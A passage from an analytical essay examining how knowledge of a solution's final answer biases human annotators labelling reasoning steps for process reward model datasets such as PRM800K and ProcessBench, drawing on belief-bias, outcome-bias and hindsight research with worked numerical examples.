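The annotator then notices a suspicious detail in step 4, of a kind that is three times as likely to appear in an incorrect step as in a correct one. The odds that step 4 is wrong rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. Although the annotator is certain that the solution contains an error, even its most suspicious step is probably correct. The table gives the same calculation for all three states of knowledge.

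| What the annotator knows about the solution's answer | Chance that step 4 is incorrect, before noticing the detail | After noticing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5% | 12% |
| It is right | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| It is wrong | 10% | 25% |

Step 4 is still the best guess in the wrong-answer solution, because each of the other nine steps now has only about an 8% chance of being the first error. An annotator who has to name a first error and can't check the steps any further would do best to name step 4, but would reject a correct step three times out of four. The detail would have to be more than nine times as likely in an incorrect step as in a correct one for an error in step 4 to be more likely than not.

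Sometimes the reference answer can help an annotator locate the error. In the PRM800K example about the greatest common factor, the model's answer was eight times the reference answer, so an annotator could look for three extra factors of 2 and would find them in the false factorisation in the third step. This use of the answer seems harmless, because the annotator can confirm the error by multiplying out the step. But many wrong answers differ from the right one in ways that don't help locate the error.

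### When a reasonable judgement makes a poor label

If an annotator thinks there is a 71% chance of an error and lowers the estimate to 36% after learning that the answer is right, they have given the answer the weight it deserves. Lowering it to 5% would give the answer too much weight, which is outcome bias. Baron and Hershey suggest that people may do this because judging by results is a useful rule when they have little else to go on, and they carry it over to situations where they have better information. An extreme case would be an annotator who can see that a step is false but still passes it because the answer is right.

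But even the annotator who arrives at 36% can produce a label that nobody wants. Suppose the suspicious detail appears in 60% of flawed solutions and 20% of sound ones, which keeps the ratio at three to one. Two annotators look only for this detail and reject a solution if they think an error is more likely than not. One is answer-blind, and the other knows whether each answer is right. The results for the 237 physics solutions would be roughly as follows:

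| | Answer-blind annotator | Annotator who knows whether the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions with a wrong answer, rejected | 50 of 83 | 83 of 83 |
| Flawed solutions with a right answer, rejected | 14 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Sound solutions, rejected | 26 of 130 | 0 of 130 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 168 of 237 | 213 of 237 |

The annotator who knows the answers is right far more often than the one who doesn't, and makes fewer mistakes even on the solutions with right answers (24 against about 36). No bias is involved. Yet this annotator rejected every solution with a wrong answer and passed every solution with a right one, including all the flawed ones, which only a reader can find. A program that compares final answers would have produced the same verdicts at almost no cost.

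The example applies to doubtful cases, since an annotator who finds a definite error can reject the solution whatever its answer. Real annotators also look for more than one kind of detail. Under the same rule, an annotator who hasn't seen the answer should reject a solution over any detail that is more than 1.2 times as likely in a flawed solution as in a sound one. If the annotator knows that the answer is right, the detail has to be more than 5.4 times as likely to justify rejection.

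A label that already reflects the answer can also mislead the people who use it. Suppose a developer receives the estimate of 36%, believes it reflects only the reasoning, and adjusts it for the fact that the answer was right. The result is 11%, because the developer has counted the answer twice. With an answer-blind estimate of 71%, the same adjustment would have given the correct figure, 36%.

Whether annotators should use the final answer depends on the purpose of the label. If the goal is the most accurate verdict on each solution, and no one will combine that verdict with anything else, annotators should use all the evidence they can get. But if the label is meant to record what a careful reader found in the steps, the answer shouldn't settle the doubtful cases. Yeadon and colleagues draw a similar distinction for language models as judges. They write that relying on a trustworthy answer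 is "not necessarily irrational", but that the judge's score then mixes checking the argument with checking the conclusion.

### Errors that never reach the answer

Reasoning models write long solutions in which they try approaches, abandon them and correct themselves. A mistake in an abandoned approach need not affect the final answer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often mistakes affect the final answer. They used solutions by three open reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) to the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024 and the 198 multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The researchers used language models to divide each solution into steps, link each step to the earlier ones it relied on, and judge whether its reasoning was correct. They could then check whether the links from an incorrect step led to an answer.

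In these three models, 79.6% of the incorrect steps led to no answer, 14.4% led to a wrong answer and 6.0% led to a right one. These percentages appear to be averages over the six combinations of model and test. If every incorrect step is counted equally, the share that led to a wrong answer falls to about 11%, because most of the incorrect steps were in answers to the science questions, where that share was smaller for GPT-oss-120B.

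The final answer is therefore poor evidence about most incorrect steps in such solutions. Whether the answer is right or wrong reveals little about a step that the model abandoned. It is also less useful to ask whether a solution contains any error. QwQ-32B's answers to the science questions averaged about 17 steps that the judging model considered incorrect. Unless a small number of solutions accounted for most of these steps, many solutions with right answers must have contained errors too, and the answer would distinguish flawed solutions from sound ones much less well than it did in the physics set.

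These results depend on how well language models can find errors and trace their effects. Lee and colleagues checked 153 of the detected errors by hand and judged 94 to be clear errors, 29 to be partly wrong and 30 not to be errors. This check didn't measure how many errors the judging model missed. They also inspected 30 of the errors that seemed to lead nowhere, and found that only 10% seemed that way because of a missing link. In most of the others, the solver had changed strategy or corrected the mistake.

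When a different language model traced the links in DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the competition problems, the share of errors that went unused barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. So the finding that most errors go unused looks fairly solid, but the split of the remaining errors between right and wrong answers does not.

Errors led to wrong answers more often in some solutions by models that don't write long reasoning. For Qwen2.5-32B, 62.7% of the incorrect steps on the competition problems led to a wrong answer. For DeepSeek-V3, the figure was 59.5% on the science questions but only 10.0% on the competition problems. Solutions in the older step-labelled datasets are probably closer to these models' solutions, since they are mostly short and fairly direct. Knowing the final answer gives an annotator better evidence about the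 steps in such a solution than about the hundreds of steps in a reasoning model's solution.

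## Do people overlook flawed steps when they know the answer is right?

They probably do, but the evidence comes mostly from other tasks. Experiments on logical arguments and peer review suggest that people accept more flawed reasoning when they find its result believable or welcome. None of the annotation projects described so far compared annotators who knew the answer with annotators who didn't, so we can't tell from their labels how many flaws people missed because they knew the answer.

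### Four ways to miss a flaw

One flawed right-answer solution, reproduced by Uesato and colleagues, concerns a boat that takes on two litres of water for every ten feet that Julia rows. She rows 20 feet in 16 seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. The model correctly works out that she has 80 feet to row, which means 16 litres of water. It then makes several mistakes:

1. It divides 2 by 10 and states that the boat takes on 0.2 litres for every 10 feet, when this is the amount for one foot.
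2. It calls the same 0.2 litres the amount per second.
3. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 1.6 instead of 16.
4. It concludes that the boat had taken on 1.6 litres, and then gives 16 as its final answer.

An annotator marked the figure of 0.2 litres for every 10 feet as the first error. Someone who knew that the final answer, 16, was right might have accepted the solution for at least four reasons.

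Annotators who see the right answer at the bottom of a solution may stop checking early and only skim the lines above it. They would then miss glaring mistakes, such as 80 × 0.2 = 1.6, as well as subtle ones. If they start carefully and lose interest, they should miss more errors in the later steps. They should also spend less time on the solution than annotators who don't see the answer.

The annotators might have filled gaps charitably. Someone who knows where the solution is going can read "0.2 litres for every 10 feet" as "0.2 litres per foot" without noticing the correction. In another of Uesato and colleagues' examples, a model writes that "there are 2 days in a day" before doubling a daily number of face masks, which is the right calculation for two days. Charitable reading should mainly cause annotators to miss garbled wording and missing justifications, rather than errors like 80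 × 0.2 = 1.6, which is false on any reading. A reference solution would probably strengthen the effect, since it contains what the solver left out.

An annotator might also notice the 1.6 and decide it doesn't matter because the final answer is correct. If so, the unmarked errors should mostly be ones the solver repaired or never used, and annotators should be able to name them if asked. The wording of the instructions should matter too. DeepMind's definition of a "major mistake" includes any incorrect information, but the word "major" could encourage annotators to leave small errors unmarked.

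Finally, annotators who suspect a mistake might see that the answer is right and conclude that they have misunderstood the step. This should mostly affect steps they can't easily check, such as an unfamiliar inequality, rather than simple arithmetic like 80 × 0.2.

Several of these could happen at once, and you can't tell from a label of "correct" which one produced it. Comparing the kinds of errors that annotators miss with and without the answer would help distinguish them. LSR-Ben's annotators classified each first error, and Sun and colleagues report that 65.1% were logical errors and 8.8% were computational. But they break these figures down by subject, not by whether the final answer was right.

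### Invalid arguments with believable conclusions

The closest well-studied effect is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested it with syllogisms, which are short arguments from two premises to a conclusion. One of them was:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
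- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises would still hold and the conclusion would be false. The argument is like cancelling the sixes in 16/64, which gives the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid step.

The researchers used valid and invalid syllogisms, half with believable conclusions and half with unbelievable ones. They usually placed the premises in a passage of about 80 words on a topic such as smoking or police dogs. Students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and decide whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table gives the percentage of conclusions the students accepted.

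| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In experiment 2, one group received the premises without the surrounding passage and answered in much the same way. In experiment 3, the instructions stressed that students should say "yes" if and only if the conclusion followed logically. They still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

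These large gaps are between believable and unbelievable conclusions. The experiments had no neutral conclusions, so part of each gap may come from students being harsh on conclusions they disbelieved. For annotation, the relevant comparison is between someone who knows the answer is right and someone who doesn't know either way, and that difference could be much smaller.

*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, describes two main explanations for why logic affects people's answers less when the conclusion is believable. The first, "selective scrutiny", is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. This is similar to an annotator seeing that the final answer is right and stopping their check of the steps early. The second, "misinterpreted necessity", is that people misunderstand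 what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. For instance, they may think it is enough that the premises don't rule the conclusion out.

In a study by Evans and colleagues, 48 of the students thought aloud as they worked. When an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, students wrongly accepted it 73% of the time if they mentioned only the conclusion, 78% if they mentioned the conclusion and then a premise, and 54% if they mentioned a premise first. Looking at the premises after the conclusion didn't seem to help, but starting from the premises was associated with better judgements. The students chose their own order, so the order may not have caused the difference.

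If selective scrutiny were the main cause of the pattern in the table, students should have mentioned only the conclusion much more often when they believed it. They did so 43% of the time for believable conclusions and 38% for unbelievable ones. Evans and colleagues considered this difference too small to explain the pattern.

Later work also suggests that people notice when an argument's validity conflicts with the believability of its conclusion. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that 157 participants were slower and less accurate when the two conflicted. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* similarly argues, based on how long people spend inspecting an argument, that they become aware of the conflict and need time to resolve it. This seems inconsistent with people accepting every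 believable conclusion unchecked. However, slower answers to valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions could account for part of the delay.

I would not conclude from this that annotators rarely stop early. A syllogism has only two premises, so there is little to skip. A solution to a competition problem can have ten or more steps, and an annotator may have hundreds of solutions to label.

### Worse judgement or a lower bar?

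People may accept more invalid arguments because they have become worse at telling them from valid ones, or because they are readier to call any argument valid. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates these two explanations. It assumes that each argument leaves an impression of strength, that valid arguments seem stronger on average, and that people say "valid" when the impression passes some threshold.

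Suppose impressions of an argument's strength follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and valid arguments seem 1 unit stronger on average than invalid ones. Someone who sets their threshold for accepting an argument at the average strength of a valid one will accept 50% of valid arguments and 16% of invalid ones. If they lower the threshold by 1.5 units, they will accept 93% and 69%. The gap shrinks from 34 to 24 percentage points, even though they can tell valid from invalid arguments exactly as well as before. Many earlier researchers had interpreted a shrinking gap like this as a sign of worse reasoning.

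Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies in which 993 participants rated their confidence. They found that believability did not generally change how well people distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) state the same view in their title, *Belief bias is response bias*, meaning that people set a lower threshold for accepting believable conclusions. *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias* considers an alternative in which the threshold stays the same and believable arguments seem stronger, whether or not they are valid. An annotator who knows the answer is right might accept a step despite doubting it under the first account, but find the step convincing under the second.

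The result may not hold for everyone, since Trippas and colleagues also found signs that the effect of belief depends on reasoning ability. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, an earlier study by Trippas and colleagues found that believability affected accuracy as well for people of higher cognitive ability, for complex syllogisms, and when there was no time limit. Doctoral-level annotators working on Olympiad problems may be among the exceptions, because they have high ability and the material is complex.

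Knowing that the answer is right could make annotators miss more flaws in two ways. If it only makes them more lenient, they will also reject fewer sound solutions. If it makes them worse at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, wrongful rejections won't fall as much, if at all. Recall, the share of flaws that annotators catch, falls in both cases. A test therefore also has to count how many sound solutions with right answers are rejected by annotators who see the answer and by those who don't.

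### Errors planted in manuscripts

Peer reviewers assess longer and messier material than syllogisms. Emerson and colleagues (2010) planted errors in a manuscript and found that reviewers caught fewer of them in the version that reported a positive result. *Emerging trends in peer review* cites this experiment and an earlier one by Mahoney as evidence that reviewers prefer papers with positive results even when the methods are identical.

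This design is nearly what a study of step labels would need. The errors are known in advance, the result varies, and the researchers count the errors that reviewers miss. The comparison's main weakness is that a positive result is not a known right answer. Reviewers might favour a positive result because it is more interesting or useful, but an annotator has no such reason to favour 16 litres over 1.6.

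Experts also miss many errors in general. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three accepted articles and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Each article had between 418 and 522 reviewers, who found an average of only 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine errors. The description mentions no variation in the articles' results. A low detection rate is therefore poor evidence of outcome bias without a comparison group.

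Teachers who mark pupils' working with an answer key do nearly the same job as step annotators. An experiment where teachers all marked the same flawed working, but only some had the key, would be more informative than studies that use syllogisms or manuscripts.

### Two annotators, one right answer

DeepMind's evaluation gives the most detailed evidence of how uncertain annotators are about solutions with right answers. Two annotators judged each solution with the worked solution in front of them. Uesato and colleagues report the percentage of solutions that both annotators marked as flawed, the percentage that at least one marked as flawed, and the average of the two annotators' percentages. The table shows results for five of the ten models.

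| How the model was trained, and how its solution was chosen | Both annotators | Average | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers; majority vote | 7.9% | 19.8% | 31.7% |
| Imitated worked solutions; majority vote | 4.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| Rewarded for right answers; chosen with an ORM | 2.1% | 12.4% | 22.8% |
| Imitated worked solutions; chosen with an ORM | 0.6% | 4.4% | 8.3% |
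| Imitated worked solutions, then reinforced with an ORM; chosen with an ORM | 0.0% | 3.4% | 6.8% |

In the top row, annotators disagreed about nearly 24% of the solutions. When one annotator marked a solution as flawed, the other had accepted it three times out of four. In the bottom row, the two annotators never marked the same solution as flawed, so the 3.4% in that row, the paper's headline figure for reasoning errors, consists entirely of objections that only one annotator raised.

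These figures are compatible with very different amounts of error. Take the top row and suppose that every objection was correct, that the two annotators worked independently, and that each had the same chance of catching any flaw. Call the share of flawed solutions p and each annotator's recall r:

p × r = 19.8% (marked by an annotator, on average)

p × r² = 7.9% (marked by both)

Dividing 7.9 by 19.8 gives a recall of about 40%, which means about half of the solutions were flawed. If annotators instead never missed a flaw, then every disagreement was a false alarm, and at most 7.9% of the solutions were flawed.

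The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes. The five marked solutions that the researchers reproduce include the false alarm over a blank line and the clearly correct objection in the boat problem. A third is harder to classify. The model has to multiply 60 cookies by $0.10. Its built-in calculation uses 0.1000000000000002 instead, but the sentence still ends with the correct result, 6. One annotator marked this as an error, but another could easily have let it pass.

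We can't tell from the disagreement whether knowing the answer caused anyone to miss a flaw. Both annotators had the worked solution, and every final answer was right, so they had been given the same information. One may have relied on the answer more than the other, but they may also have defined a major mistake differently, or one may have read less carefully. Uesato and colleagues' own explanation is that errors are subtler in solutions with right answers, which would produce the same pattern.

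Agreement between two annotators doesn't show that they judged a solution correctly, because knowing the right answer could lead both to overlook a flaw and pass it. To find out whether the answer was the cause, other annotators would have to judge the same solutions without seeing it. Yeadon and colleagues made this comparison with language models as judges, but not with people.

The comparison between models is more reliable than the percentages. Under majority voting, the model rewarded for right answers had more flawed solutions than the one that imitated worked solutions, in every column. This order would stay the same if annotators overlooked the same share of flaws for both models. But they may have overlooked a larger share for one model, since flaws could be harder to spot in fluent solutions than in garbled ones.

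### Why the measured rates may be too low

In ProcessBench, the share of right-answer solutions with flawed steps ranged from 3.5% on the easiest problems to 51.8% on the hardest. Zheng and colleagues found that this share rose with difficulty for every model and that no model stood out. The share was 16% in the newer physics set. Sun and colleagues don't report a figure for LSR-Ben.

All of these rates depend on what annotators noticed. If p is the true share of flawed solutions among those with right answers, then:

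measured rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × share of sound solutions rejected

ProcessBench measured an 18.8% rate of flawed solutions for the MATH problems. If annotators caught 70% of the flawed solutions and never rejected a sound one, the true rate would be 27%. If they also rejected 5% of the sound solutions, it would be 21%. If they rejected 10% of the sound solutions, it would be 15%, and the published rate would be too high. Knowing that the answer is right probably makes annotators less likely to reject any solution, sound or flawed, which lowers the measured rate and makes an underestimate more likely.

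ProcessBench's requirement that three experts agree removes many individual slips, but it doesn't solve this problem, because all three could have seen that the answer was right. The requirement may also lower the measured rate of flawed solutions among those with right answers. Experts agreed less often about solutions with errors, so ProcessBench probably discarded a larger share of them. Suppose 30% of right-answer solutions are flawed, and ProcessBench discards 40% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. Only about 24% of the remaining solutions would be flawed.

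A solution with a wrong final answer must contain an error, so Zheng and colleagues could discard the few wrong-answer solutions in which annotators had found none. No similar check exists for right-answer solutions, because an annotator who misses the only error will mark the solution as error-free, which is consistent with its right answer.

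## Do people judge steps more harshly when they know the attempt failed?

In experiments, people rate the same decision as worse when they learn that it turned out badly, and doctors find more fault with the same medical care when they know the outcome was bad. These results probably apply most to step labels that call for an opinion, such as whether a step was reasonable, and least to labels for steps that anyone can check.

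### One operation, two results

Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were the same. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70 points. Each student rated both versions, and many said they had repeated their earlier rating, which probably made the gap smaller.

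The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but as a group these seven still rated the successful decisions higher. Four students said they had ignored the outcome, and all four showed the bias. In a later experiment, the researchers kept only ratings from students who said that outcomes shouldn't count, and there was still a gap of 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30. So when an annotator sincerely says they ignored the final answer, that is weak evidence that they did.

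Another experiment used gambles for small sums of money, and participants also learned what the rejected option would have paid. On the same 60-point scale, they rated a choice 9.9 points higher when it won than when it lost. They rated a decision to turn down a gamble 5.0 points higher if the gamble would have lost than if it would have won. Annotators with a reference solution might make a similar comparison, and think less of a valid approach because they know another one works.

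In the last experiment, participants had good reason to judge a choice more harshly after a win than after a loss. They imagined another student drawing cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching made sense after a black card but was questionable after a red one, which suggested that the unknown deck had more red cards than black. Yet when both draws won, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. When both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

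In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, having registered their main analyses in advance. Each person saw only one version of the case. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had.

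Most of these participants thought the outcome should count, so part of the gap may reflect a different understanding of the question, which clear instructions might reduce. But the 44 who said it probably or definitely should not count also gave higher ratings after success (1.71 against 0.96). Ratings were much more spread out after failure, which suggests that knowing about the failure made some people far harsher and barely affected others. If annotators differ in the same way, part of the effect would appear as disagreement between them.

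As Aiyer and colleagues point out, neither study had a group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so the gap could come from more generous ratings after success instead of harsher ones after failure. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* included such a group. In that study, 191 clinicians, most of them emergency physicians, rated the quality of care in four cases. In three cases, ratings were lower with a bad outcome than with either a good outcome or no stated outcome, so harsher judgment after failure explains at least part of the gap. In the fourth, about a headache, the researchers had designed the care to be excellent, and the outcome made no difference. Knowing that an attempt failed may likewise not change how annotators rate a plainly valid step.

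### Doctors reviewing other doctors

Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Reviewers rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 cases. Because every patient was harmed, the reviewers were responding to the severity of the injury.

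In the more recent *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors of trainee doctors graded and commented on the diagnostic reasoning in six written cases. In one, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovers or turns out to have the clot. On the Dutch scale from 1 to 10, where 6 is a pass, the average grade was 6.26 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones. Supervisors also made more negative comments after bad outcomes (2.35 per case, compared with 1.80).

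About 97% of the feedback concerned the trainee's reasoning, not what happened to the patient. The supervisors found more to criticise in the reasoning when the patient got worse, just as an annotator who knows the answer is wrong might sincerely report a flaw in a step. Van Sassen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Zwaan and colleagues, in which physicians identified twice as many errors in the same diagnostic process when the diagnosis proved wrong.

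### Facts that look different afterwards

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003) gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group saw four possible outcomes but wasn't told which was true. Four other groups were each told that a different one had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage. In all 24 comparisons, people who were told that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than people who weren't told, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one set of students, for example, those who weren't told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%.

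The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each fact in the passage had mattered. The fact that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses got 5.8 from students who believed that the British had won and 4.1 from those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. Knowing the outcome could also change how important a reasoning step seems. An annotator might barely notice an unusual substitution in a successful solution but see it as the turning point in a failed one.

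In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they hadn't known the outcome, and they overestimated how much they would have foreseen. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three replications. One repeated this second experiment with 890 people and succeeded, and the other two failed. This mixed record makes Fischhoff's finding somewhat less secure than Baron and Hershey's.

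### How much is a step like a decision?

Raters have to use their judgment to decide whether five more years of life are worth an 8% risk of death, because no calculation can settle it, and knowing the outcome can influence that judgment. An annotator can check 16 ÷ 16 = 1 by arithmetic alone, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people label steps like this one.

Choosing an approach is more like the bypass decision. A solver who tries to count arrangements by listing cases doesn't know whether the list will stay manageable. OpenAI asked annotators whether a smart person might reasonably have tried such a step, so they were rating a decision made under uncertainty. Knowing the result could affect their ratings much as it affected those of Baron and Hershey's students.

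A wrong answer, unlike the patient's death, proves that there was an error. Annotators who know the answer is wrong are therefore right to judge the whole solution more harshly, and bias can only appear in which steps they reject.

A death may also provoke anger or a wish to blame someone, which a wrong answer to an algebra problem presumably doesn't. But the effect appeared in the gambles too, where nobody was hurt and at most a few hundred dollars were at stake.

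### How suspicion becomes a label

An annotator who knows that the answer is wrong has to place the error somewhere. Take again a ten-step solution with exactly one error, equally likely to be in any step, and suppose the annotator has accepted the first eight. Step 9 now has a 50% chance of being wrong, and if it is fine, step 10 must be wrong. For an answer-blind annotator who expects errors in 45% of solutions, as in the physics set that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, the chance at step 9 is only 7%. The annotator who knows the answer is wrong is right to grow more suspicious if they have checked the earlier steps correctly. But if they missed the real error in step 3, they will end up certain that one of the remaining steps is wrong, and may blame a sound one. Pressure to find an error can therefore lead annotators to place it too late as well as too early.

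The definition of a bad step also matters. OpenAI's rules let annotators reject a true step as unreasonable or hard to verify, so an annotator who distrusted a step could mark it negative without finding anything false in it. Under Yeadon and colleagues' strict rule, the same annotator would have to name a false statement.

Annotators can also mark a sound approach as wrong because the attempt failed. If a solver lists cases and miscounts them, the error is the miscount. But an annotator who knows the count is wrong may decide that listing cases was a mistake from the start, particularly if the reference solution uses a neat formula. DeepMind's rule encourages this judgement, because annotators must decide whether the solver would have to undo the step, and that is easier to believe when the solution has failed.

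Annotators who label a batch of mostly wrong answers, like PRM800K's second phase, learn to expect errors. Most of the steps can still be correct, so an annotator who expects steps to be wrong as often as solutions will reject too many correct ones. This could happen even if annotators couldn't see how the solution ended.

### A slip in the last line

Suppose a cyclist rides to a town at 20 km/h and returns by the same road at 30 km/h, and the problem asks for the average speed over the whole trip. The reference answer is 24 km/h. A model writes:

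1. The distance is not given, so suppose the town is 60 km away.
2. The ride out takes 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours.
3. The ride back takes 60 ÷ 30 = 2 hours.
4. The whole trip is 120 km and takes 5 hours.
5. 120 ÷ 5 = 25, so the average speed is 25 km/h.

The only error is the division in step 5, since 120 ÷ 5 is 24. Step 1 looks as if the model has invented a fact, but it is valid, because the distance cancels out. For any distance d:

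average speed = 2d ÷ (d/20 + d/30) = 24

An annotator who compares 25 with the reference answer knows that something went wrong. Averaging 20 and 30, a common mistake on this kind of problem, also gives 25, so the annotator may expect a misunderstanding instead of a slip in division. Step 1 is the only unusual line, and "it made up a distance" sounds like a good reason to reject it. If the final answer had been 24, the same annotator might well have found step 1 clever.

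If an annotator blames step 1, the first-error label moves from step 5 to step 1. The table shows the effect on the other labels under two projects' rules.

| Step | Accurate label | If the annotator blames step 1: PRM800K, phase 2 | If the annotator blames step 1: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Negative | Incorrect |
| 2 | Correct | None | Incorrect |
| 3 | Correct | None | Incorrect |
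| 4 | Correct | None | Incorrect |
| 5 | Incorrect | None | Incorrect |

Under OpenAI's rule, labelling stops at step 1, so the dataset gets one false label, loses three correct ones and never records the real error. Under DeepMind's rule, four of the five labels are false. In a benchmark like ProcessBench, a model that correctly identified step 5 as the error would be marked wrong.

Most annotators would probably catch this division. In a solution to an Olympiad problem, the real error may be as hard to check as the unusual step that comes before it. Requiring three annotators to agree helps if they blame different steps, but less if the same unusual step makes them all suspicious.

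### When sound work appears to fail

Now suppose that whoever wrote the answer key averaged the two speeds and got 25. A solution that divides correctly and ends with 24 is sound, but it looks like a failure to the annotator, and step 1 is again the obvious one to blame. The flawed solution that ends with 25 looks like a success. Language models acting as judges also sometimes blame sound steps when researchers give them a false reference answer.

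The annotator could report the problem as broken, if the project allows it, but they would have to trust their own work over the key, which is hard to do. They could also mark only the last line as incorrect because it doesn't match the key. That label would be false too, but it wouldn't affect the labels on the earlier steps.

Grading errors by software are usually less harmful than a wrong answer key, which misleads the annotator as well as causing the software to misgrade. If the software rejects 0.25 because the key says 1/4, an annotator can see that the two are equal.

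OpenAI's method of choosing solutions could make both problems more common than in the full pool. A good PRM gives sound solutions high scores, including those wrongly counted as failures because of errors in the software or the answer key. Suppose 20 of 1,000 solutions marked wrong are actually sound, and OpenAI sends annotators the 100 with the highest scores. If those 100 include 12 of the 20, sound solutions make up 12% of the batch but only 2% of the pool. Lightman and colleagues treated high scores for such solutions as mistakes, but in these cases the scores would be correct.

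### Which mistakes survive the discard rule?

ProcessBench and LSR-Ben both discarded wrong-answer solutions in which annotators had found no error. This removes solutions whose errors the annotators missed, but it can also discard accurate labels while keeping false ones.

If ten sound solutions conflict with a faulty key, and annotators correctly find no error in seven but blame a valid step in the other three, the rule removes the seven with accurate labels and keeps the three with false ones. Whatever the numbers, every sound solution left in the wrong-answer group has a false label. The rule has a similar effect on flawed solutions, since it drops a solution if the annotator admits to finding no error but keeps it if the annotator guesses, even wrongly. Annotators who know about the rule might guess more often.

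Zheng and colleagues had to discard fewer than 1% of solutions for this reason. That could be because ProcessBench's answer keys are very clean and its experts very thorough, or because experts who know an answer is wrong almost always find a step to blame. We can't tell which from the discard rate alone.

The rule doesn't catch errors that annotators miss in right-answer solutions. Sun and colleagues had someone inspect annotation quality across all subjects in LSR-Ben, but they don't describe rechecking these solutions specifically. In wrong-answer solutions, the remaining labeling mistakes are errors marked at the wrong step. Both effects make the labels agree with the final answers more closely than the reasoning warrants.

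### Harsher, or just more careful?

Someone who knows that a solution failed has a good reason to read it closely, and close reading finds real errors. The study of trainee doctors is compatible with this view. The trainee overlooked the other diagnosis in both versions, so supervisors who criticised the reasoning more after a bad outcome may have judged it more accurately, while those who saw a good outcome may have been too generous. The headache case is also compatible with it, since the clinicians were no harsher after a bad outcome when the care was excellent.

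DeepMind's training labels give this view some support on easy problems. Its annotators usually agreed on the first mistake, which suggests that most errors were too obvious to leave much room for bias. In the physics pilot, pairs of annotators agreed on the exact step less than half the time, which left much more room for bias.

Researchers could distinguish careful reading from harshness by taking solutions whose first error is known, for instance because they planted it, and randomly choosing which annotators see the reference answer. The table uses invented numbers for 100 solutions with wrong answers.

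| What the annotator marks | Answer-blind | With the answer, if it makes people more careful | With the answer, if it makes people harsher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true first error | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| A valid step before it | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| No error | 30 | 10 | 10 |

Recall rises from 70% to 90% in both cases, so counting only flagged solutions would show the same improvement. The second row differs because harsher annotators reject more valid steps, while more careful ones correctly locate errors they would have missed. Real results would probably show some of both effects.

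The researchers could also include sound solutions and tell some annotators that the answers were wrong. Any step these annotators rejected would be rejected by mistake, since careful reading would find no real errors. Having annotators write down why they rejected each step would also help. If suspicion is the cause, the extra rejections should mostly cite vague grounds such as "unreasonable" or "hard to follow", and few should point to a specific false statement.

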